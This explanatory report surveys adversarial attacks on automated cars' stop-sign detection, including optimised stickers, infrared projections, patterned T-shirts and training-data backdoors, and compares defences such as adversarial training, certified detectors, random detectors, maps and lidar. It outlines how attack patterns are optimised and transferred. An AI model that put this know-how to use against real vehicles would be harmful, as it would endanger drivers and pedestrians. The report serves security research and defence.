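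An attacker chooses which sign to alter, so a low error rate in ordinary driving does not limit the harm from an attack. The example requirement allows one missed sign in 3.3 million encounters, so a fleet that passes a million signs a day could miss about one every three days and still meet it. If someone makes a single sign undetectable and 20 of the fleet's cars pass it each day, the fleet misses 20 signs a day at that junction alone, about 66 times the rate the requirement allows.

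### How a pattern misleads a network

Training adjusts a network's weights to fit the images, whereas a program designing an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. It places a pattern on a picture of a stop sign, runs the detector and measures how far the output is from the attacker's goal, such as no detection. It then works backwards through the network to find how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, alters the pattern slightly and repeats these steps.

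A pattern fitted to one photograph usually fails on the street, because the car's camera captures the sign from many distances and angles. Attackers therefore optimise the pattern's average success over many random views, a method known as expectation over transformation. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues used this method to design patterns for clothing. Their program pasted the pattern into street scenes at random sizes, positions and angles, and adjusted it until it worked in many of them.

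An average success rate can hide distances at which the pattern rarely works. Wang and colleagues rebuilt RP2, a sticker attack from 2018, and tested it on the network they had designed it against. The network missed the stop sign in every frame from 25 to 30 m away, but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 m.

Carmakers keep their networks secret, so an attacker usually has to design the pattern on a public network and hope that it also works on the car's, which researchers call transfer. Patterns can transfer because networks that learn the same task from similar images tend to rely on similar features. But Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Outline of Deception* that there is no widely accepted explanation of why such patterns work. Nobody can reliably predict whether a pattern will fool a particular car without trying it.

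*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how well different appearing attacks transfer between detectors. Earlier researchers had optimised one pattern pixel by pixel against the detector YOLO v3. It produced a false stop sign in 98.6% of test images with that detector but in no more than 20.4% with any of the seven others, probably because it exploited peculiarities of YOLO v3.

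Ma and colleagues instead used an image generator to make whole pictures, such as a sign with a ghost painted where the word STOP would be. They designed their attack against YOLO v5, where it succeeded in 82.2% of images. Its success rate averaged 82.7% across all eight detectors.

They also removed one feature of the stop sign at a time and asked 100 people whether they still saw a stop sign. Without the word, people recognised a stop sign in only 19% of the images, but the detector still reported one in 82%. Without the octagonal shape, the detector reported one in 62%. They made only three images for each feature, but the result suggests that people rely mainly on the word while networks rely more on shape and colour. If this is true of many networks, a red octagon without the word could fool many of them at once.

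### From stickers to training data

Ji and colleagues date the first prominent reports of such attacks to 2013. Those attacks altered digital images, which is of little use to an attacker at the roadside. Eykholt and colleagues attacked real stop signs with a method called RP2 ("robust physical perturbations"). They put printed black-and-white stickers on a sign, which caused a traffic-sign classification network to misread it.

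Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected in 2017 to tests on cropped pictures. They also argued that a detector in a moving car has many chances to recognise the same sign, and that a pattern that fools it at one distance may fail at the next. The stickers did not fool the detectors they tested.

Among earlier attacks, Wang and colleagues list one that Lu and two co-authors themselves published later in 2017, which hid a physical stop sign from a detector. A version of RP2 for detectors appeared in 2018, followed by SIB ("Seeing isn't Believing") in 2019 and FTE ("Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles") in 2022. Lu's point about the moving car still mattered, because a hiding attack has to work throughout the car's approach to the sign.

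A backdoor attack happens earlier, during training. The attacker needs access to the training data, and adds pictures of stop signs that carry a small mark and are labelled as speed limits. The network learns to read marked stop signs as speed limits but still reads ordinary ones correctly. The attack does not have to transfer from another network, because the car's own network has learned the mark. A normal test set does not reveal the backdoor, because none of its signs carry the mark. Carmakers therefore also have to check any public datasets, outside labelling and networks trained by others that they use.

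### New ways to carry a pattern

Stickers across the middle of a sign are easy to notice, and the attack fails if they are removed before a car arrives. Ji and colleagues therefore confined their pattern to a narrow band around the sign's edge and matched its colour and texture to the sign. The band covered on average less than 10% of the image. With full access to the network, they reached peak success rates of 80% to 92% against four classifiers.

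Those models classified cropped images of signs. For the physical test, the researchers printed the altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone and cropped the photographs. The results therefore don't show that a car's detector would miss such a sign on a street.

Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, projected a pattern onto the sign with an infrared lamp. People cannot see the light, but a camera without an infrared filter records it. They argue that many modern cars lack the filter because it adds cost and makes the camera worse in low light. In tests on stored images, they made classifiers label stop signs as speed limits in up to 76% of German cases and 98% of American ones. When any wrong label counted as a success, patterns designed on one classifier fooled another in 56% to 77% of cases.

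Daylight is the main obstacle to this attack. The lamp's patterns were clearly visible in surrounding light of up to about 1,100 lux, but Ma and colleagues measured about 7,000 lux under cloud and 18,000 in sunshine. The attack is therefore mainly a concern at dusk, at night or in places such as covered car parks.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues disguised their pattern as a red camellia flower and put it on pedestrians' T-shirts. Because a T-shirt is much smaller than a stop sign, they also split the flower between two pedestrians so that it appeared as one larger picture from the camera's position. They tested this in the CARLA simulator at a junction where they had removed the stop sign. The simulated car used Simlingo, the only one of 27 candidate driving programs that stopped properly at real stop signs.

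| Pedestrians | On their T-shirts | Car stopped for a false stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| One, standing or walking | Optimised pattern | 0 of 10 runs in each case |
| Two, standing | Optimised pattern | 0 of 10 |
| Two, walking beside the car | Optimised pattern | 5 of 10 |
| Two, walking beside the car | Ordinary flower | 3 of 10 |
| Two, walking beside the car | Nothing | 1 of 10 |

Walking probably mattered, because it kept the picture in view for longer. If walking made no difference, results as far apart as five stops and none would occur about 3% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. But the optimised pattern may have contributed nothing. If it and the ordinary flower worked equally well, results as far apart as five stops and three would occur about 65% of the time, by the same test.

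Simlingo also reported a stop sign about as often with the pattern (about 22 times per run) as with the ordinary flower (23 times). On YOLO v5, the network used to design the pattern, the pattern had succeeded in 33% of images and the flower in 0.7%. The pattern's advantage over the flower therefore seems not to have transferred to Simlingo, although the flower also fooled the car in some runs.

### Four production cars on a rooftop

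Researchers have never tested most of these attacks on a production car. Wang and colleagues tested three of the older ones on four production cars, which they call C1 to C4, and presented the results in 2025 at NDSS, a computer-security conference. To protect the manufacturers, they list five models (a Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, all from 2023 or 2024) without revealing which four they tested. C1 recognizes stop signs, C3 and C4 recognize speed-limit signs, and C2 recognizes both, which gives five functions to attack.

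Wang and colleagues chose RP2, SIB and FTE because each had already hidden signs in physical tests from networks it wasn't designed on. None of the original researchers had published their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. On the original networks, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE did about as well as the published versions, and the rebuilt SIB did better. They designed a version of each attack on each of two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. They then tested every version against all five functions, driving each of the 30 combinations three times.

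The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The cars approached each sign from about 50 m away at 5 mph, the site's speed limit. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit sign as it passed. All four cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | C1, stop sign | C2, stop sign | C2, C3 and C4, speed limit |
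|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |

Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. Both successful combinations targeted C2's stop-sign function, one using RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and the other using SIB designed on YOLO v5. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

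The published success rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. RP2 had the lowest rate, but one of its two patterns fooled C2 every time. FTE had the highest, and its paper had reported that it fooled a production car of an unnamed model, but it fooled none of these four cars.

An attack in this test counted as successful if an icon was missing from the display. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether a car failed to brake.

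### What sign memory does to an attack

Wang and colleagues think sign memory may be a major reason for the low success rate. To test for it, they parked each car, put a sign in view for one to three seconds and then hid it for 20 to 60 seconds. They then drove past the spot where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every run, and C1 in none. An ordinary tracker keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most, so the three cars evidently stored the sign's position until they passed it.

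Sign memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attack that always fails in one half of the car's approach and always works in the other, so it succeeds in 50% of frames. But a car with sign memory needs to detect a sign only once, whether the sign is real or false. A hiding attack with this pattern therefore fails on every approach, while an appearing attack succeeds on every approach.

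To calculate this for other cases, they divide the approach into moments just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. The number of moments is

m = d / (v × t)

where d is the distance over which the car can normally detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to memorise one. If the attack fools the detector with probability f₁ in the first moment, f₂ in the second and so on, then

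hiding success = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing success = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

Suppose an attack has an independent 50% chance of working at each of ten moments during an approach. A hiding attack, which must work at all ten, succeeds in 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, of approaches. An appearing attack, which needs to work only once, succeeds in about 99.9%.

The formulas greatly change how effective the published attacks look. Against the network it was designed on, RP2 hid the stop sign in an average of 56.8% of frames, but by this calculation in only 6.6% of approaches, mainly because it worked so poorly between 5 and 10 m. SIB's hiding attack fell from 87.1% of frames to 45.1% of approaches. The SIB researchers' appearing attack scored far lower than their hiding attack when Wang and colleagues counted frames. With memory included, however, it succeeded in 87.6% of approaches,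 almost twice the hiding attack's rate.

The formulas assume that the moments are independent, which is the mistake described earlier for frame errors. Suppose an attack works throughout the approach in one kind of light and fails throughout in another, and each kind occurs half the time. The attack still has a 50% chance of working at any one moment, but hiding a sign now succeeds in 50% of approaches instead of 0.1%, and making one appear succeeds in 50% instead of 99.9%. Real attacks probably fall between these extremes, so sign memory helps less against hiding attacks than the formula implies.

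A slower car has more chances to detect a sign, which probably made the rooftop test easier for the cars. If a car can detect a sign from 30 m and needs one second to memorise it, it has about 13 chances to do so at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. If an attack had a 50% chance of hiding the sign each time, it would work every time in about 0.01% of approaches at 5 mph and 21% at 30 mph.

A more serious problem is that the formula counts any detection as a failed attack, even one that comes too late for the car to stop. At 30 mph, a car braking hard on a dry road needs about 26 m to stop. RP2 hid the sign in practically every frame between 20 and 30 m, so a car relying on that network would usually recognise the sign too late to stop at the line. The formula gives the attack a success rate of 6.6%, although the car would have entered the junction in most approaches. At 5 mph, the stopping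 distance is under 3 m, so a late detection still leaves time to stop.

The same objection applies to appearing attacks, but there late detection can make the attack less effective. If the car detects a false sign only a few metres ahead, it may display an icon but not have time to stop. For both kinds of attack, testers need to record whether the car recognises the sign and how far away it is when it first does so.

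### Does memory explain why the attacks failed?

Sign memory cannot explain the difference between the two cars that read stop signs. Two of the six patterns worked on C2, which has sign memory. All six failed on C1, even though hiding attacks should have been easier on a car without sign memory. Some other feature must have protected C1, perhaps its network, training images, camera or detection threshold.

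Wang and colleagues offer two guesses about why a production car was more vulnerable than the public networks. The manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, which would make real signs easier to hide. Or the car may still have been using an old network, because new designs take years to reach production. Neither guess involves memory, and nobody outside the company can check either one.

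The way the test scored stop signs also weakens the explanation. An attack failed if the car displayed the sign before passing it. If even a brief display counted, a single detection could defeat the attack on C1 just as it could on a car with memory, so memory would have made little difference to the stop-sign results.

Memory is a more plausible explanation for the speed-limit results, in which all three cars resisted every attack. These cars display the sign only as they pass it, so they must keep it in memory. But no car without memory was tested on speed-limit signs, so the results can't separate the effect of memory from that of a better network.

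Wang and colleagues also applied their formula to six public detectors that the attacks had not been designed on. The attacks hid the stop sign in 39.1% of frames on average, which the formula converts to 12.6% of approaches. They say the similarity to the 6.67% from the cars supports their explanation. However, the calculation assumes the effect of memory, so it shows only that memory could produce a result of that size. A direct test would run the same car with its memory on and then off, which would need the manufacturer's help.

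### What three runs and four cars can show

Three failed runs are weak evidence that an attack does not work. By the calculation used earlier for missed signs, at 95% confidence, each failed combination could have a true success rate of up to 63%, and the two successful ones could have true rates as low as 37%.

Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would be unlikely to change the results, because nothing varied between the three runs and each approach gave the car many chances to detect the sign. This is only partly convincing, since all three runs used the same printed pattern in similar light. They also had practical reasons to stop at three, because three runs with each of 14 signs took over two hours per car and they estimated that 30 runs would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change. Earlier researchers who tested production cars had tried each attack only once.

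The attacks failed in all 54 runs against C1, C3 and C4 combined, so their average success rate against those cars is probably below about 5%, if the runs were independent. This estimate applies to three old attacks in bright sunshine at walking pace. It doesn't cover night, road speeds or a pattern that someone has refined against one of these cars.

Wang and colleagues also claim that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They divided the total sales of all five brands on their list, about 4.4 million vehicles, by the number of vehicles sold that might have had sign recognition, at most 13.3 million.

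The numerator is too large. It includes an untested brand, and leaving that brand out lowers the share to between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was. It also counts every vehicle a brand sold, which assumes, for example, that a Toyota pickup has the same camera and software as a Camry. Testing one car cannot establish that, especially since the four cars differed so much from one another. The evidence for stop signs is weaker still because only two of the four cars read them. The study shows that old attacks can reliably fool at least one production model but don't fool every model. It cannot establish what share of cars on the road are vulnerable.

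### Other tests on whole vehicles

Wang and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had tried printed sign attacks of this kind on a production car. One was the 2022 test of FTE on an unnamed model, and the other was a 2024 test of an appearing attack on a Tesla.

Ma and colleagues have since tested their generated pictures on production cars from two leading brands. One of the cars could not read stop signs, so they used false 5 km/h speed limits and false "children crossing" signs. They drove past each picture ten times, with it either straight ahead or to the side, and moved the car away between runs to clear its memory. A passenger watched the cars' displays, which showed the false sign in 97% of runs.

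This is far above the 6.67% for hiding attacks, as expected if the cars had sign memory. But the attacks, signs and cars also differed, so memory may not be the main reason. Ma and colleagues chose pictures that transfer well between networks, whereas two of the three older attacks did poorly on unfamiliar networks even in their developers' own tests. The 97% result also does not show that a false stop sign would work equally well, or that a car would brake for one.

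Ma and colleagues tested braking in a simulator. The simulated car stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs and never stopped for those of three earlier attacks. They attribute this mainly to the distance at which the detector recognised each picture. It recognised theirs from farther away, but SIB's only at close range, too late to affect the car's decision.

The network's failures often don't affect what the vehicle does. Nguyen, Lee and Husain's *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a network miss its target more than 70% of the time without changing what the whole driving system did. Similarly, Simlingo reported more stop signs when the single pedestrian wore the flower T-shirt than when the T-shirt was plain, but the car never stopped for those signs.

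Success rates from different studies cannot be ranked because they count different things. Ji and colleagues count misread pictures, Ma and colleagues count frames in one test and dashboard icons in another, and Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues count stops. Only a count of stops measures what the car did, and so far those counts come from simulators.

People also have to overlook a pattern for it to stay in place. When Ma and colleagues showed their pictures to 121 people, about 21% took the picture for a real stop sign, compared with 90% for an actual one, and 41% thought they might see it in daily life. Most therefore found it odd, although drivers would look at a billboard less carefully than people answering a survey.

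### Has an attack caused a crash?

Researchers staged all the attacks described here, and none of the studies documents a crash caused by someone altering a sign to fool a car. Such a crash could still have happened, and investigators could easily have overlooked the cause. Stickers look like ordinary vandalism, and projected infrared light leaves no trace. The car's records might show only that the software detected no stop sign, as they would if a branch had covered the sign.

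To prove an attack, investigators would need the sign or the car's camera images. They could then run the car's network on the images with and without the pattern to see whether the pattern alone caused it to miss the sign. In a car with driver assistance, they might never run this test, because the driver was responsible for stopping and police can simply report that the driver ran the sign.

Simpler attacks require no knowledge of neural networks. Anyone can remove a stop sign or put a bag over it, which affects human drivers as well as automated cars. Putting up a real stop sign in the wrong place is also a more dependable way to make cars brake than displaying an image optimised to be detected as one.

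An optimised pattern is useful mainly to someone who wants automated cars to fail without human drivers noticing anything. Robotaxis are the most exposed, because nobody on board can correct the error and a company may run the same network in every car. A pattern that works on one car will probably work on the rest of the fleet until the company changes the software or someone cleans the sign.

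## Safeguards for when the detector is wrong

A car will eventually approach a stop sign that its detector misses, perhaps because of stickers on the sign or a van parked in front of it. Engineers can make the detector less likely to miss signs, or add a separate safeguard that detects misses or makes them less dangerous. Sign memory already provides some of this protection, but only for signs that the car has detected at least once.

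### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, developers add images altered to fool the network to its training set, with the correct labels, so that it learns to find a stop sign despite the pattern on it. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small YOLO detector this way on altered stop signs. They compared it with the ordinary version and with their own defence, also called AdROD, which uses randomly generated detectors. They counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the object, mislabelled it or placed its bounding box badly.

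| Object and attack | Ordinary detector | Trained on altered stop signs | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, RP2 | 70.1% | 15.3% | 18.0% |
| Stop sign, FTE | 85.1% | 18.7% | 21.8% |
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 72.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Pedestrian, rectangular patch | 68.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Car, patch in a fixed place | 91.3% | 61.4% | 24.7% |
| Mean average precision, clean images | 0.562 | 0.539 | 0.541 |

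Adversarial training cut the success of attacks on stop signs by about three quarters and added no computing time in the car. It hardly helped with pedestrians, because the training had included only altered stop signs. *IPG* (2025) likewise reports that a network tends to resist only the kinds of patch used in its training. Developers cannot train on every kind, because a patch can appear in so many places in a scene that making a new one for each training step is impractical.

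The loss on clean images was small here, although an average over 80 classes doesn't show what happened to stop signs. The loss can be much larger. In a Qualcomm study, *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) tried RobustDet, a redesigned detector that processes suspicious images with different weights. Its mean average precision on clean images was 0.198, compared with 0.302 for the ordinary detector. Under attack, RobustDet scored 0.062 and the ordinary detector 0.002. They think better tuning could improve both of RobustDet's scores.

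Cars pass far more ordinary signs than altered ones, so hardening a detector against altered signs can increase total misses if it makes the detector even slightly worse at recognizing ordinary ones. Suppose a fleet passes a million ordinary signs a day, and hardening causes one extra miss per million. If 20 cars pass an altered sign before someone cleans it, hardening prevents at most 20 misses. It therefore reduces the total only if someone alters a sign more often than about once every 20 days.

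### Defences that come with a proof

An attacker who knows how a defence works can design a pattern to get round it. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences on images of pedestrians and found that such attacks got past many of them. Several defences look for a suspicious patch and blank it out. One of these, SAC, was fast but easy to bypass. Another, PAD, resisted attacks well but took about 30 seconds per image, and in tests with printed patches it sometimes mistook people for patches. In a car, a defence with a similar fault could blank out a real sign in the camera image.

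Provable defences guarantee that no pattern within stated limits can hide a particular object, however clever the attacker. *DetectorGuard* (2021) was the first for detectors. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, improved on it with a simple method:

1. Draw evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image.
2. For each line, black out one side and run an ordinary detector on the other, then swap sides.
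3. Add any objects found in these half-images to the ordinary result, and remove duplicates.

If a patch lies wholly on one side of a line through the image, blacking out that side removes the patch. To certify an object, a separate program tries every permitted patch position and checks that, for each one, the detector still finds the object in at least one half-image without the patch.

The tests on COCO images assumed one square patch covering 1% of the image. With one of the two detectors that Xiang and colleagues tried, ObjectSeeker certified 41.5% of objects if the patch was far away and 15.5% if it could lie on the object. DetectorGuard certified 13.7% and 3.0%. ObjectSeeker lowered average precision on clean images by only one percentage point.

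The lower figure is the relevant one for stickers on a stop sign, and distant signs are even harder to certify. With ObjectSeeker's usual 30 lines in each direction, the vertical lines in an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels are about 62 pixels apart and the horizontal ones about 35. A stop sign 50 m away is about 25 pixels wide through a 60° lens, so at most one line in each direction crosses it. If a sticker lies across those lines, every half-image that shows part of the sign also shows part of the sticker. If no line crosses the sign, the same is true of a sticker anywhere on it. The method therefore cannot certify such a sign against stickers in every position on it.

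Extra lines would help, but ObjectSeeker is already slow. Wu and colleagues found that it took 96.6 times as long as the plain detector, or about 1.4 seconds per image on their test computer. A car at 30 mph travels 19 m in that time. ObjectSeeker also isn't the best defence on average, despite its proof. Zheng and colleagues tested defences against one patch and measured an average precision on pedestrians of 0.69 for ObjectSeeker and 0.87 for the best defence without a proof.

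Newer provable methods are mostly for classifiers. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends the guarantee to networks that list several kinds of object in one image. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that guarantees an alarm on attacked images, including some that the classifier misreads even without a patch. Neither method locates signs within an image.

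### AdROD's random detectors

AdROD generates ten slightly different detectors when each frame arrives, so an attacker cannot fit a pattern to them in advance. Its central part is a HyperNetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights. The HyperNetwork uses random numbers to produce small changes to a standard detector's weights. Each of the ten detectors receives its own scrambled copy of the image, with the pixels shuffled inside 4-by-4 blocks. Wu and colleagues trained the system only on clean images, so it doesn't depend on examples of particular attacks.

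Ten detectors also produce more false detections. Raising the score threshold doesn't solve this, because it also removes attacked signs, which tend to get low scores too. Wu and colleagues noticed that the detectors disagree more about attacked signs than about false detections. AdROD's continuous mode therefore keeps a low-scoring detection only if it is among the ten detections with the most disagreement. It then merges the result with the standard detector's output. This mode cut the speed on their test computer from 66.9 images a second to 5.4.

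An on-demand mode uses less computation by running only the standard detector until a tracked object suddenly vanishes for three frames. It then runs the random detectors one after another until one finds the object again. This mode ran at nearly full speed in ordinary driving and processed 13.9 images a second during an attack.

In an outdoor test, Wu and colleagues approached a stop sign bearing a printed patch, starting from 20 m away. The patch had no effect on the standard detector beyond 12 m, but it worked in every frame between 8 and 4 m. With the defence running, the attack succeeded in 2.5% of frames over the whole approach in continuous mode and 5.8% in on-demand mode. The defence was weaker in another test, which used a different camera on a vehicle moving at 20 km/h. One patch still succeeded in 31% and 35% of frames in the two modes, down from 76% with no defence.

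In the first test, a car with sign memory would probably have coped without AdROD, because the standard detector found the sign before the patch took effect. Such a car would probably not need the on-demand mode in general, since that mode starts only after the car has detected a sign and lost it. The continuous mode would add more, because it can find a sign that the standard detector never detected.

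In a simulation of the whole car, the undefended version drove past a patched sign without stopping more often as its speed rose from 20 to 40 km/h. With the defence in continuous mode, the car always stopped. In on-demand mode, it failed to stop in rare cases at 40 km/h, when it had too few frames to track the sign before losing it.

Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew everything about AdROD except the random numbers. The best of these attacks succeeded in 25.7% of images, compared with 19.5% for an attack designed without that knowledge. When the attacker optimised the pattern against ten sample detectors instead of two, its success rate fell from 62% to 22% even against the undefended detector. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that it is hard to fool many different detectors at once. It could also mean that their program missed patterns that a better one would find.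 AdROD does not protect against false signs.

### Checking one network against another

A car often runs several networks on the same camera image, so engineers can compare their outputs. Chen and colleagues compared a detector with a segmentation network, which marks the pixels belonging to each object. Their program counts the objects that both networks report with the same label in roughly the same place, and calculates

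consistency = 2 × matches / (objects from the detector + objects from segmentation)

A score below a chosen threshold triggers an alarm.

In a road test, researchers printed a stop sign with a pattern designed to hide it from the detector and drove towards it from 50 m away. The detector missed the sign at 25 m and 20 m, but the segmentation network still found it. The software logged an alarm but did not pass it to the driving system, so the test doesn't show that the car would have stopped. At 30 mph, an alarm at 25 m would come slightly too late even for a hard stop on a dry road. The pattern targeted only the detector, and an attacker who knew about the check would target both networks.

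Chen and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on stored images, changing pixels all over each picture, which a person with stickers cannot do. The attack nearly disabled both networks while making their outputs more alike. The average score was still only 0.52, compared with 0.91 for clean images, so the check could detect most of the attacks.

The formula can hide a missed stop sign when there are many other objects in view. Suppose that a street contains 20 objects and the detector misses only the sign, while the other network finds all 20. The score is 2 × 19 / 39, or 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. If the sign is the only object, the same miss gives a score of zero. A carmaker would do better to compare the two networks' stop-sign detections separately from their other detections.

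An alarm also doesn't identify which network is right. An attack on one detector reduced its mean average precision from 0.302 to 0.002. The same attack reduced the score of a segmentation network with the same backbone (the layers that extract features from the image) from 0.198 to 0.015, but that of a segmentation network with a different backbone only from 0.210 to 0.094. Similar networks gave the most reliable alarms because the attack disrupted both in different ways, but this leaves the car with two bad lists of objects. To recover the missing sign, the car needs a second network that still works.

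When two networks both report no sign, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may have been trained on the same images. Chen and colleagues tuned all their networks on the same collection of driving scenes, and the five detectors in the NIST study all learned from COCO. If the shared images contain few stop signs on school buses, or the labels omit them, every network may be poor at finding them. Adding a sixth network trained on the same images would not help much. In the NIST tests, all five detectors failed on the sign obscured by a person at 25 mph. Training each network on different data reduces this problem, but the networks still share a camera, and none of them can find a sign hidden behind an ambulance.

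### Maps that store stop signs

A map of stop-sign positions can help when the camera misses a sign, such as when a branch or van hides it, the lens is dirty or the sign has stickers on it. The car works out where it is, looks up the next sign on its route and prepares to stop. The map also lets the software search harder where a sign should be, for example by lowering the detection threshold only there.

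Somebody has to survey the roads and keep the map current. A new sign is missing from the map until the next update, which is most dangerous where local drivers are also not used to stopping. A temporary sign at roadworks may come and go between updates. A map cannot usefully store a hand-held sign, because the worker can turn it from "stop" to "slow" in a second. The stop sign on a school bus moves with the bus and applies only while the driver has it extended. The car depends on its cameras to detect these signs, although a map or a live warning of roadworks could help it anticipate them.

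Vassilev and colleagues note that the car's estimate of its own position can also drift. If the estimate is off by a few metres, the car can assign a sign to a parallel service road or put the stop line in the wrong place. Matching the map against buildings and kerbs reduces the error, but snow can hide the kerbs.

The software must never reject a sign that the camera has detected just because the sign isn't on the map. If it treated the map as complete, the safeguard would make the car ignore new signs.

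### Other sensors and clues from the street

Lidar can find a sign's reflective plate in the dark, but Chen and colleagues point out that only the camera can read it. Rain and fog can degrade both sensors, and a van parked in front of the sign blocks both.

Lidar is more useful for preventing the crash that a missed sign might cause. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues studied a program that separates lidar points on the ground from points on obstacles without using a neural network. The program does not need to identify an obstacle, because the car must avoid hitting a truck and a wall alike. Engineers can use the program's geometry to calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the lidar to detect it at a given distance. They can then calculate a safe maximum speed from the detection distance and the car's braking ability, which nobody can yet do for a large neural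 network.

This check would not make the car obey a stop sign, because Bansal and colleagues deliberately leave out road-sign information. It might still stop the car for a truck on the crossing road. But the car needs 26 m to stop from 30 mph, so the lidar must detect the truck while the car is still that far from the junction. If the truck is travelling at the same speed and will reach the junction at the same moment, it is also 26 m from the junction at that point. A building on the corner can block the lidar's view of it, and towns often put stop signs at junctions with such poor views.

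A stop line, a narrow road meeting a wide one, or a queue of cars stopping one by one can also suggest a stop sign. These clues take little extra work to use because the car already detects lane markings and traffic. However, many similar junctions have no stop sign, painted lines wear away or get covered by snow, many human drivers roll through, and sometimes there is no other traffic to observe. The clues are therefore better used as a reason to slow down and look again than as proof that a sign exists.

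### Noticing trouble and slowing down

While the car is driving, a runtime monitor checks whether the network is working in conditions it can handle. One type compares the network's internal activity with that recorded during training and raises an alarm if the two differ greatly. Another runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. Vassilev and colleagues warn that this method can take too much computing for live driving, which is one reason they compared separate networks instead.

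Monitors may flag unfamiliar scenes, such as a dust storm or a street full of carnival floats, but they may also raise an alarm when the detector is working well. They can fail completely when a branch covers a stop sign, because an image of a tree contains nothing unfamiliar. The software would have to detect that something is blocking its view of the place where a sign normally stands.

When a car has reason to doubt its detector's output, slowing down gives every other safeguard more time. At 20 mph a gentle stop takes about 25 m, half the distance needed at 30 mph. In the NIST run with an ambulance in clear weather, a car braking hard from 30 mph would have stopped about 12 m past the sign, compared with about one metre past it from 20 mph. Driving at the lower speed adds less than four seconds over 100 m. A robotaxi can also stop and ask a remote human for help, but only if its software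 detects that help is needed.

### When two safeguards fail together

Suppose two safeguards each miss 1% of stop signs. If their misses are independent, both miss the same sign in 1% of 1% of encounters, or 100 in a million.

If half of each safeguard's misses have a shared cause, such as a van that blocks both the camera and the lidar, that cause alone makes both fail in 0.5% of encounters, or 5,000 in a million. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Coincidences between the safeguards' other misses add about 25. The second safeguard therefore only about halves the number of missed signs, instead of dividing it by 100. A third with the same weakness would still leave about 5,000.

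A map and a camera have different weaknesses, but both can miss the same sign. Suppose the detector misses one sign in 10,000 and the map lacks one in 1,000. If these failures were independent, the car would miss one sign in 10 million, well within the example requirement of one in 3.3 million. But unmapped signs include hand-held and bus-mounted ones, which are also hard to detect. If the detector misses one in 100 unmapped signs, the car misses one sign in 100,000 overall, 33 times the permitted rate.

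Testing each safeguard separately on random signs would not show whether they miss the same signs. Engineers should test the second safeguard on the signs that the first missed. If a detector has missed 200 signs and the map lacks 20 of them, the map covers the other 180, or 90% of the misses, regardless of its score on ordinary signs.

### The false stops that caution adds

If a car stops whenever either of two safeguards reports a sign, it misses fewer signs but stops for the false alarms of both. Suppose each safeguard misses 1% of signs and reports one false sign per 1,000 km, and their errors are independent. The car then misses 0.01% of signs and makes two false stops per 1,000 km. If it stops only when both report a sign, it makes almost no false stops but misses about 2% of signs.

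In Xiang and colleagues' tests, the attack alarm DetectorGuard gave a false alarm on 2.4% of clean COCO images with one of the object detectors. If it ran on every frame at 25 frames a second, the same rate on the road would mean a false alarm every 1.7 seconds on average. A car could not brake for every one, so the software has to wait for several alarms in a row before braking, which delays its response to a real attack.

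A car that always obeys its map will make false stops where a road authority has removed a sign but the map still shows it. Under the error budget's assumptions, one missed sign does as much expected harm as eight or nine false stops. Suppose the detector misses 10 signs per million encounters and the map catches all of them. Preventing those misses offsets the harm of about 85 false stops. If one mapped sign in 10,000 is no longer there, the car makes 100 false stops per million encounters, so the map does slightly more harm than good.

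A better rule would depend on what the camera can see. If something blocks the place where the map shows a sign, the car should stop. If the camera has a clear view of an empty pole, the car can slow down, check the crossing road and report the mismatch so that someone can correct the map. Stickers could make the detector miss a real sign, so the software should confirm that the sign is absent without relying on that detector, for example by checking the lidar data for a reflection from the sign's plate.

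## What has gone wrong on public roads

Many of the publicly recorded cases of automated cars running stop signs involve the signs on school buses. An American school bus has a stop arm, a hinged stop sign that swings out from its left side while children get on or off and red lights flash. Other drivers must stop until the arm folds back, usually in both directions if the road is undivided. From September 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past extended stop arms in Atlanta and Austin, often after slowing or stopping.

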